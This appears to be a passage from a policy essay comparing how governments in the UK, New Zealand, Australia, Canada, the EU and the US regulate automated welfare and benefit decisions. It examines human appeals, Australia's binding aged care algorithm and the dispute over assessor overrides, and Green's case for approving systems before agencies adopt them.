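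Coglianese and Lai do attach conditions. An agency should automate a task only if it has:

- the money and expertise to build and oversee the system
- a goal precise enough to state mathematically, which "fairness" is not until someone defines it
- plenty of relevant data
- data that fit the people the system will judge, which may stop being true in a recession or a pandemic

On this view, the system should still do better than the officials it replaces, and an agency could run the two side by side for a while to find out whether it does. An agency that followed this advice would probably avoid the worst failures.

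Their argument still leaves two gaps. The first concerns timing. *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires a hearing before welfare payments stop, so an American agency could let software propose a cutoff but would have to keep paying until a human had heard the recipient. This costs more than holding the hearing after the cutoff, but does much less harm when the software is wrong. The second gap concerns what the human may consider. In the most automated arrangement that Coglianese and Lai describe, the machine's decision is final "subject only to judicial review." Judicial review tests only lawfulness, so a lawful but mistaken decision could stand without any person reconsidering it.

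Coglianese's own reservation is about empathy. He thinks an automated government could be more accurate, more accountable and fairer than the present one and still fail people by never listening to them. The *Mathews* factors hardly cover listening. He rejects a right to a human decision as the remedy because it would preserve all the errors of human officials to keep one human virtue. He would rather have courts develop a right to empathy, and have agencies use the staff time that automation saves to talk to people about their cases.

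Giving people a sympathetic official to talk to is an attractive idea, but an official who cannot change the result may only make matters worse. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* won a hearing before someone who had to listen and could also rule in their favor. An appeal to a person with that power seems a better answer to Coglianese's worry than sympathetic staff who lack it.

### Britain moves the human to the end

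Article 22 of the GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the European Union, let organizations make significant decisions by machine alone only in a few situations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's guide for London's councils, the old restrictions now cover only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A public body can automate other decisions on the grounds that it is carrying out a task in the public interest. A council could therefore automate a decision about someone's income more easily than one about their disability.

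The old rule gave agencies a reason to involve a person before each decision, because Article 22 then did not apply, but that reason has largely gone. According to Shoosmiths, a human is still key to reviewing a decision afterwards but arguably no longer has to be involved before it is made.

In exchange, the law requires organizations to give people information about every solely automated decision with significant effects, let them comment on it, provide human intervention if they ask, and let them contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, warns organizations in draft guidance not to confuse this intervention with human involvement, which determines whether the decision was solely automated.

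ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) sets a fairly high standard for human intervention. The reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, the training to understand the system's limits, and access to all the data the system used and anything new the person sends in. The affected person has to be able to start the review, so spot checks by the organization don't count. The organization has one month to respond, or three if the case is complex. It should also track how often its reviewers change results, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty.

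If organizations follow it, the person gets a real review. But the Act guarantees only a review by the organization that made the decision. Vos's pensioner needed a court, and any right to a court or tribunal must come from another law. Ministers can also specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. If they accepted a quick glance at the screen, a decision checked that way would no longer count as solely automated, and the person would lose the four safeguards.

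### New Zealand stops where discretion begins

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill passed its third reading in late May 2026. The Ministry of Social Development makes millions of decisions a year, and the bill lets it automate more of them. New Zealand Government (2026) said that automation would apply to decisions that "are straightforward and do not require discretion," and that this would free case managers to spend time with clients. It also promised that decisions would remain open to challenge.

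The limit resembles Germany's. It suits human appeals because a mistake in applying a fixed rule is easier to prove than a mistake of judgment.

Still, a simple rule can be wrong, as Robodebt's was, even though applying it took only arithmetic and no discretion. The facts that go into a simple rule can also require judgment. Whether two people who share a flat are a couple may change what each receives, but once someone has ticked a box to answer that question, the calculation looks entirely mechanical.

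### Australia lets machines exercise judgment

Australia has gone further in the law governing its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The government's 2026 bill allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations." iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that these include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind.

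Ed Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, and two colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney objected in a submission to the Senate. They knew of no Australian law that had ever expressly allowed this. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, used an invented benefit to show which decisions need human judgment. A computer can check eligibility if the benefit goes to every citizen on a certain database, but a person has to assess each case if it goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. The bill required the agency's chief executive to write a procedure for automating such decisions, apparently covering only their objective parts, but the three wanted firmer limits in the law itself.

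Their objection about review is the stronger one against the view that an appeal makes automation acceptable. The bill let the chief executive replace a computer's decision that was not "correct or preferable," but barred the chief executive from delegating that power. Ordinary staff could not use it to fix a mistake they had spotted, and nobody could compel the chief executive to consider a request. Under the existing law, chief executives cannot review their own decisions, so Brennan and colleagues feared that the change would also restrict internal review. They asked for clarification because the bill stated that the new power did not limit other review rights.

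They were also concerned about planned rules under which a computer-assisted assessment of a person's needs would count only as an "input" into the person's plan. The independent tribunal could then order a new assessment but could no longer change the plan directly. That would be a serious loss, because in 2024–25 the agency's decision changed in 73 percent of the cases that people took to the tribunal.

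The government's explanatory memorandum described a computer's recommendation, with human oversight of the final decision, as an appropriate check. But according to the submission, nothing in the bill's text required that oversight.

The bill passed the Senate on August 18, 2026 and the House the next day, and became law with royal assent on August 20 (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force.

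Parliament's amendments did little to meet Santow's objection. In July the House added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review in 2029 that must examine rights of appeal, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarizes the Senate's changes, lists none on automation. The power to automate evaluative judgments and the chief executive's sole power to replace those judgments therefore seem to have survived.

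Weisenberger writes that the law removes the right of appeal, but this appears to be an overstatement. One Senate amendment treats a request for reassessment as refused if the agency has not answered it within 90 days, so the person can then seek a review. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would generally stop federal agencies from automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

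### What the appeal has to provide

People can't use an appeal they don't know about or argue with a decision they don't understand. The British regulator wants organizations to explain the decision and how to challenge it when they deliver the result. The NDIS bill's automation provisions, as introduced, required the agency to tell people that a computer had acted, and Brennan and colleagues wanted them to require reasons as well. The same law gives people more protection over debts. Under another Senate amendment, the agency must tell participants why they owe money and give them 28 days to respond before it decides whether to recover the debt, a safeguard that would have helped Robodebt's victims.

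People must also be able to afford the appeal and to survive while they wait for it. The reviewer has to look at the case afresh, because running the same data through the same software will give the same answer.

If any of these is missing, a machine that makes fewer mistakes than officials can still leave more people with a wrong decision. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and reviewers correct three-quarters of the wrongful refusals that people appeal. All the figures here are invented:

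| | Wrongful refusals | Share appealed | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide first | 8,000 | 40% | 2,400 | 5,600 |
| Software decides first, appeals unchanged | 7,000 | 40% | 2,100 | 4,900 |
| Software decides first, appeals halve | 7,000 | 20% | 1,050 | 5,950 |

The software is better as long as people appeal as often as before. If a confusing letter deters half of the people who would have appealed, the agency does more harm than its officials did, even with better first decisions. The same happens if people keep appealing but reviewers trust the software and correct half as many mistakes. In every row, most of the people wrongly refused never get the right answer, so the quality of the first decision matters more than the promise of an appeal suggests. Whether this view works therefore depends heavily on real appeal rates, which a later section covers.

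Letting machines decide first may also make it harder to train human reviewers. Appeal judges and senior caseworkers mostly learned their work by deciding ordinary cases, which machines would decide under this view. Vos worries that people may become unable to check a machine's decisions, and Coglianese and Lai advise agencies to test a new system early, before they lose human expertise that they can't get back. An agency could keep some first decisions for its staff as training, but it would give up part of the savings.

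## The view that the algorithm's result should bind the official

Unlike supporters of a human appeal, some people see human changes to the software's answer as the problem. They would have a trained person collect the facts and an algorithm determine the outcome from them, and they would bar the official who signs the decision from choosing a different outcome. Australia has run home care for older people this way since November 2025.

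### The case for removing discretion

The main argument for this view is that the state should treat like cases alike. Sam Rae, Australia's aged care minister, made it in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Perth* (2026). He said that when an assessor sits with someone who needs care, "the natural human inclination" is to get that person the best thing available. The impulse is decent, but it means that a person with the same needs and a stricter assessor gets less. The US Social Security judges who differed widely over disability claims were also exercising discretion.

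If assessors can raise people's funding case by case, either the budget has to grow or more people have to wait. At the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 Australians had ongoing home care packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. With a fixed rule, the government can estimate how many people will qualify for each level and budget for them. "A $40 billion system has to be sustainable," Rae said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio Melbourne* (2026). He also said that over-allocation under the old system had left A$4 billion unspent, according to HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026).

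Supporters add that the law often leaves officials no choice. A clerk, for example, isn't expected to waive an income limit for an applicant she likes. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae said that human assessors collect the clinical data and the automated part only applies the Aged Care Rules, which "have to be the same for everyone." On this account, the law binds the official, and the software applies it quickly. A minister also has to defend a bad rule in public, which doesn't happen with thousands of separate judgments by assessors.

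Rae also credits the new system with shortening waits for an assessment, which once lasted up to 10 months and now have a median of under a month. But this is a weak argument against overrides, because an algorithm runs just as fast when an assessor may occasionally reject its result.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool works

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire with two algorithms attached. An assessor visits or calls the older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances, using one or more of 11 established clinical tests where relevant. The first algorithm assigns the person to one of eight funding levels in the Support at Home program, to a more basic program, or to nothing. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a one-level mistake changes a person's funding by between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according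 to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. The second assigns a priority. In June 2026, people with urgent priority got their package within a month, while those with standard priority waited seven to eight months.

Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what a person is able to do. For example, a hypothetical woman of 84 can dress herself but can't shower or cook safely. The second covers how well her present help, such as her daughter cooking for her every evening, meets her needs. The third adds "compounding factors," meaning anything that makes her case more complex than those of other people with the same abilities and help.

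*Aged care single assessment system*, by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based. It does apply the same fixed rules to everyone, but its third layer consists of regression equations, which are formulas fitted to earlier data, like those in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA's designers knew which defendants had later missed court. The critics in the Hindustan Times say the IAT's designers should likewise have studied what care people needed and whether it led to good outcomes, but that no public evidence suggests they did. Instead, experts estimated how much support people with given answers would need. An assessor who disagrees with the IAT is therefore, in effect, disagreeing with several other experts, who may well be better judges on average but have never met the 84-year-old woman.

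After the algorithm runs, a second official called the assessment delegate signs the decision. The delegate checks that the assessor did the work properly but cannot pick another funding level or priority. Assessors still prepare the support plan and can recommend a short-term program or a nursing home instead of ongoing home care.

Rae is right that people take part at every step, but once the answers are entered, none of them can influence the level. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a European court might well call the decision solely automated. Australia's system would come close to meeting Germany's condition for full automation, because the department concluded that the law left its officials no discretion.

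### How assessors lost the override

The department did not always plan it this way. It tested the questionnaire on 22,002 people in a pilot that began in April 2023, then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. At that stage, Taylor Fry understood that further testing would help decide how far a human kept final responsibility. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system could do without a human decision-maker.

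Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance from the department also promised assessors an override. But on October 31, 2025, the day before the program began, the department issued a new assessment manual that limited overrides to short-term programs and residential care. Assessors were not to use the function to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. The override button stayed in the software and still prompted for a reason, but managers planned to monitor who used it and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers.

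The staff talking points for informing those organizations give two reasons. The first is consistent and equitable outcomes. The second is that the Aged Care Act requires officials to classify people by the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department considered section 81-10 of those rules "prescriptive," so that nobody could approve an ongoing level other than the one the tool produced. Staff also drafted a reply to complaints that assessors were losing their clinical judgment, saying that assessors would still use that judgment when they filled in the assessment.

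The legal reason may well be correct. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the result. But this does not mean that Parliament openly chose to bind them. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) told the Senate that section 81-10 does not mention overrides and that he had found the ban on page 37 of a user guide. He sits on the committee that examines such rules, and he said nobody had suggested to it that guidelines would stop assessors from overruling the tool.

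The published rules were incomplete, which is a bigger problem for the argument from law. In October 2025 an official wrote in an email that the Rules spelled out the algorithm's first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. The same official thought independent experts could examine the algorithm, since it wasn't a black box. The department did not publish information about it until October 6, 2026. For eleven months, officials had to accept results that came partly from formulas missing from the Rules, whereas the clerk with the income limit applies a limit anyone can read.

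The consistency argument also has a gap. The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but people choose the answers. An assessor decides which clinical tests to use and how to record a woman who can shower only on good days. An assessor who knows how the tool behaves and thinks she needs level 4 can probably record her bad days. It is hard to know how often assessors do this because, unlike an override with a written reason, it leaves no record that the department can count and audit.

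### Requests for review

People who disagree with their classification have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 requests since the IAT became mandatory in November 2025, or about 140 a month, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system, or about 14 a month. Some of the increase must come from the larger number of assessments and the newness of the program, but these are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

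By early June 2026 the department had finalized 606 of the requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalized |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

The department changed 22 percent of all the decisions in the table. Among the 224 requests in which it either affirmed or changed the decision, it changed 59 percent. Neither figure is the tool's error rate, though critics will prefer the second and the government the first.

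The people who asked for a review had reason to think something was wrong, and the energy or family support to pursue it, so the decisions they challenged were probably worse than average. A reviewer may also change a result that the algorithm calculated correctly, because new information has come in or because an assessor entered a wrong answer. Conversely, a reviewer bound by the same rules as the algorithm may affirm a result that any geriatrician would reject. Rae said that the existing review suits complaints about the clinical assessment, whereas other requests came from people whose needs the tool "doesn't neatly capture." Withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because a person may withdraw after a new assessment has solved the problem, or may have given up or died.

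Officials had done 260,000 assessments in six months and about half of one percent of people had sought a review, so Rae concluded that "well above 99 per cent of the time, the system is working accurately." That would follow only if everyone with a wrong result asked for a review. Many people don't know the reasoning behind their level, as the Hindustan Times piece points out, and that makes a result hard to dispute. A frail person who gets level 3 instead of level 4 may also be grateful for level 3 and not ask for a review.

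Other evidence suggests real errors but doesn't show how common they are. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that Australia and New Zealand's society of geriatricians wrote to ministers in April 2026 that the system was failing to identify key risks. It also reports that an official told senators the most common complaint from assessors was "less about the outcome and more about the ability to override." That distinction is puzzling, because assessors who are happy with an outcome have no reason to override it.

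### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on October 26. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how answers became results, which made the IAT a "technological black box." The department had also not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and giving people a way to have them reviewed, the other on having a body audit them. Anderson welcomed the October 6 release but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

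Anderson disputed the consistency argument, writing that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent," as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also doubted that the department understood key parts of the legal framework it had created. The department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This is perhaps the most damaging finding, because the system's fairness depends on the quality of the answers entered, but it got less attention than the missing override.

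The department defended its preparation by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that those trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Both statements can be true, because a questionnaire that worked well when a human made the final funding decision has not been tested as a replacement for that human.

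The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Anderson said that many outcomes were inappropriate, but complaints can support that statement without showing what share of 260,000 assessments went wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and extensive needs. The tool gave her a priority that meant waiting ten or eleven months.

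The central one of Anderson's ten recommendations was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which in government replies usually means rejecting it.

### Changing the rule or allowing exceptions

Someone who believes in binding results would respond to the neurological case by fixing the rule for everyone in that position. The government did this in June 2026, when it created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease because the tool had repeatedly rated rapid decline as less urgent than it was. This approach has some merit, because if assessors had been free to correct such cases quietly, people with attentive assessors would have done well and the rule might never have changed. But the fix took seven months, which is a long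 time for someone with that disease, and it helped only people with a diagnosis common enough to get its own rule.

On July 2 the Senate passed a bill from the opposition, the Greens and the independent David Pocock, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result they judged wrong and require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. It would also give anyone assessed under the system since November 1, 2025 a right to reassessment if they thought the algorithm's result was wrong.

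As Aged Care Insite describes it, the override would apply where an assessor thinks the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. If so, it could raise people's funding but never lower it. That is humane, but it is also the version most open to the budget argument, since every correction would cost money and none would save any. Rae put the cost at A$6 billion to A$11 billion and said waits would grow by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. One extra level is worth at most about A$20,000 a year, so for the override to cost A$6 billion in a single year, assessors would have to raise 300,000 of the program's roughly 390,000 people by the largest step. The estimate is easier to believe if it covers several years or assumes that people move up several levels. According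 to a figure that Rebekha Sharkie, an MP from the small Centre Alliance party, cited in Parliament, the program also underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, so money was not its only constraint.

Facing defeat in the Senate that morning, Rae announced an escalation pathway. A delegate who thinks the answers are right but the resulting level is wrong could send the case to the head of the department, called the System Governor, who could exercise discretion. Rae thought families should not be able to start the process. The arrangement resembles the chief executive's sole power under the new disability insurance law. It is probably the best compromise for someone who cares about consistency, because one office would make all the exceptions and could treat them alike. It could also become a bottleneck, and Anderson doubted it would be enough.

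The Senate continued to press the government. On August 18 it passed a non-binding motion, printed in the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), calling on the government to abolish the IAT and reinstate overrides. The same day it passed the disability insurance bill, which allows computers to make evaluative judgments, so it evidently did not object to automated decisions on principle.

On October 16 the government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. A Senate committee was not satisfied, and its interim report in November made 19 recommendations on home care, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. The timing matters to someone who is declining quickly, because an assessor with an override could correct the level before the decision goes out. The existing review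 takes up to 90 days, and Rae conceded that escalation would add time for some people.

The government has also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report in the first half of 2027. The review could measure how often clinicians agree with each other and with the IAT, which the debate has lacked so far. Two qualified clinicians would each assess the same random sample of people, without seeing each other's conclusions or the tool's. If the clinicians disagreed with each other about as often as they disagreed with the IAT, an override would mostly replace one uncertain answer with another, and the government's case for consistency would look strong. If they agreed with each other but not with the tool, it would be very hard to justify making assessors accept its result. Other programs provide evidence on a separate question, whether officials who can depart from an algorithm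 do so in the right cases.

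## The view that control belongs before a system is adopted

Australia made the results of its aged care algorithms binding in November 2025 and expects an independent review of them in 2027. Supporters of prior control would put the review first. They think the decision to adopt a system matters most, because the agency has already bought the software and organized its work around it by the time an official considers an override or a tribunal hears an appeal.

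### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan has argued for this view most fully. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 relied on officials' discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that none of these approaches reliably protects people, because most of the research he reviewed found that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

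Human oversight is difficult partly because an agency usually buys an algorithm expecting it to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green thinks catching those mistakes is harder than making the prediction unaided, and that training helps only somewhat.

Green's second criticism is that the promise of oversight makes people accept systems they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy of a sentencing score but allowed its use because judges could exercise discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it has to be good enough for that use. This slightly oversimplifies the choice, since a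 court could let a score decide a close case without letting it decide every case. But he is right that giving judges discretion does not improve a bad score.

Human oversight also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators surely deserved some of the blame, but they had not chosen the software. This part of Green's argument would hold even if human overseers were good at their job.

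### Justify first, then ask the public

Green would replace human oversight as the main safeguard with a process in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. Some uses would fail immediately because they cross a "red line," and he gives police facial recognition as an example. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake:

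- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most or all of the work.
- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.
- In the two mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

Under this test, software could check a statutory income limit, but a bail judge should see a risk score, even an accurate one, only if there is evidence that judges decide better with it.

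The agency would get that evidence from experiments, first with ordinary people, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the tool. It would also need a plan for monitoring those officials afterwards. The trial of Australia's aged care tool would not have been enough, because it did not test the tool without a human override.

Even small choices about what officials see on screen may need this kind of testing. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of handling a prediction that the software rates as uncertain. The software can hide the prediction and leave the official to decide alone, or show it with a warning. Uncertain predictions tend to be more common for groups with little past data, so hiding them would more often leave members of those groups with slower and less consistent decisions. They argue that the warning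 is safer under British equality law, though nobody yet knows whether it leads to better decisions.

In Green's second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency can use the algorithm. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how it dealt with them.

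### Software and the reason for having agencies

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), the law professors Calo and Citron give a constitutional reason for controlling systems before agencies adopt them. The US Constitution assigns lawmaking to Congress, which hands much of its power to agencies on the theory that they have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. An agency that runs on software its staff can't explain has given up that expertise and flexibility. Arkansas officials, for example, admitted in court that they did not know how their home care algorithm worked. Calo and Citron ask why a legislature that liked automation wouldn't hire the software company itself.

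Automation can also hide the fact that an agency is making new law. Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through notice and comment. Some contradicted the law, and one had caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars. An individual appeal was unlikely to get that question removed, but a public review before launch might well have caught it.

The argument is weaker when an agency's experts write the rules, understand the software and can change it. Calo and Citron accept this, and want agencies to adopt technology that adds to their expertise. They reject buying a system to save money and then learning what it does from lawsuits.

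### Predictions that no review could rescue

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticize making decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions of what will happen to them. They identify seven recurring flaws and argue that these undermine the usual claims that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. They would treat these decisions as illegitimate by default and require developers to show how a particular system avoids the flaws.

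One flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A score may correctly identify a defendant who is likely to miss court without showing whether to jail him or text him a reminder. Another flaw is that the data often measure something other than what the agency cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. Many social outcomes are also hard to predict.

Reviewing cases afterwards does little about these problems. A reviewer can correct a defendant's record and recalculate his score, but the new score will still predict arrests. The argument is weaker when the prediction only decides who gets help, such as a court reminder, because a mistake does little harm. It doesn't apply to systems like Robodebt, which made no predictions, so it cannot be the whole case for prior control.

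### What Canada requires

Canada has one of the most developed systems of prior control. Before a federal department launches an automated system, it has to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. The requirements for each level below come from the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

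| Level of impact | Share of maximum risk score | Expert reviewers | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or none | 0–25% | None | Software or a person | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Software or a person | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

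Departments can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting reviewers. At the lower levels, they need only give a general explanation of common results, while at the higher levels they must explain each refusal to the person concerned. At every level they must tell people what recourse they have, but the 2023 text creates no new appeal.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025, to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Under the 2026 guidance, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the system's impact level, and recourse is still required at every level.

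The directive covers more than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it includes systems that only give an officer a score or a summary. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive also covers rule-based systems if people used their own judgment to write the rules, which would include a tool like Australia's aged care questionnaire. But the directive excludes the tax agency, and software that only automates calculations or applies clear legal criteria. The second exclusion is risky because a department that believed it was only doing arithmetic, as Robodebt's defenders might have said, could conclude that it needed no assessment.

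The scoring has weaknesses too. If officials don't know the answer to a risk question, the instructions tell them to choose the option with the lowest score, so missing information makes a system look safer. A department's risk score also drops by 15 percent if it earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk. Suppose a system scores 95 of the 169 possible risk points, or 56 percent, which is Level III. The reduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48 percent, which is Level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision.

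### The European and American versions

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The body must then notify a regulator of the results, but does not need the regulator's permission to proceed. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, Article 27 is due to apply from December 2, 2027.

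In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. These include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight, and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that can't comply is supposed to stop using the system, although its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. An agency could therefore try to avoid the rules by calling a score one factor among many, an argument that would not work in Canada.

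All three governments have adopted much of Green's first stage by asking agencies to justify a system, but almost none of his second, because the executive still decides whether to use the system. They are also clearer in asking agencies to describe or provide human oversight than in asking for proof that the oversight works.

### A Dutch register and a Canadian visa system

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city that comes closer to Green's model. Its aldermen, who are politicians, approve or reject algorithms before staff can use them, relying on the results of risk assessments. The city also lists its algorithms in a public register, which had 18 in use. The researchers looked at one called Avola, which applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers, with eight people from the city, the ombudsman's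 office and civil society groups.

The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the city had found. When the researchers obtained the rights assessment, they saw that the city did not track how often Avola was wrong. The aldermen had therefore approved the system without its error rate, the figure they most needed. When asked about errors, officials had written that the problem was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it." One staff member attributed the gaps to a lack of expertise or resources.

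The study found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's rights, and its accounts of how a wrongful refusal might happen are hypothetical. It provides good evidence about the quality of one assessment but none about the quality of the city's welfare decisions. Article 27 of the AI Act might not have helped, because the Act may not cover software that only applies written rules.

Canada reviewed its visa triage system more thoroughly. The system sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only an officer can refuse anyone. The government's research council reviewed the model, a decision tree, praised its transparency and suggested trying more complex models. The immigration department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. Control before adoption seems to have worked here as its supporters hope, by keeping the software simple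 enough to check.

The assessment did much less for applicants. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer, and that outsiders could not verify many of the department's claims about fairness. The assessment rated the system Level II and described its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact." On Reddit, applicants were trying to work out how much money they needed in the bank and whether their nationality counted against them. One person wrote that a friend had reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour layover and was refused a transit visa, partly for insufficient funds.

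These posts show that people didn't understand the decisions, but not that the algorithm caused the refusals or delays. Only about 5 percent of the 3,227 posts in the sample dealt specifically with visitor visas, and people whose applications go smoothly have less reason to post. A better criticism is that the assessment treated the system's effects as moderate and reversible, even though a delay can't be undone and a visa that arrives after the wedding or the birth is of little use.

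### Paperwork and the individual case

Critics can cite both studies as evidence that assessments become paperwork. The officials who fill in the form usually want the project to go ahead, and a vague answer rarely stops it. Supporters can reply that even a weak process makes an agency list its systems and think about their risks, and that the Dutch researchers could criticize the city's answer about errors only because the city had to write one. Supporters would have a stronger reply if a missing error rate were grounds for refusing approval. This would cost more, and de Troya and colleagues warn that public bodies are already short of resources.

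Elected politicians may also approve bad systems. Australia's Parliament debated its disability insurance law and still let computers make evaluative judgments. People on welfare or applying for visas are rarely a majority, and foreign visa applicants cannot vote. Green's red lines partly address this problem, but someone has to set them, and a legislature that wants to save money may set very few.

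Coglianese would probably add that Green holds algorithms to a higher standard of evidence than anyone applies to officials. The US Social Security judges who disagreed so much about disability claims never had to prove that their discretion improved outcomes. If an agency has to wait years for permission to replace a process like that, people will suffer from the delay. In practice, rejecting an algorithm will often mean keeping the old process unchanged, although Green says it doesn't have to. It would be fairer to hold both to the same standard and adopt whichever does better.

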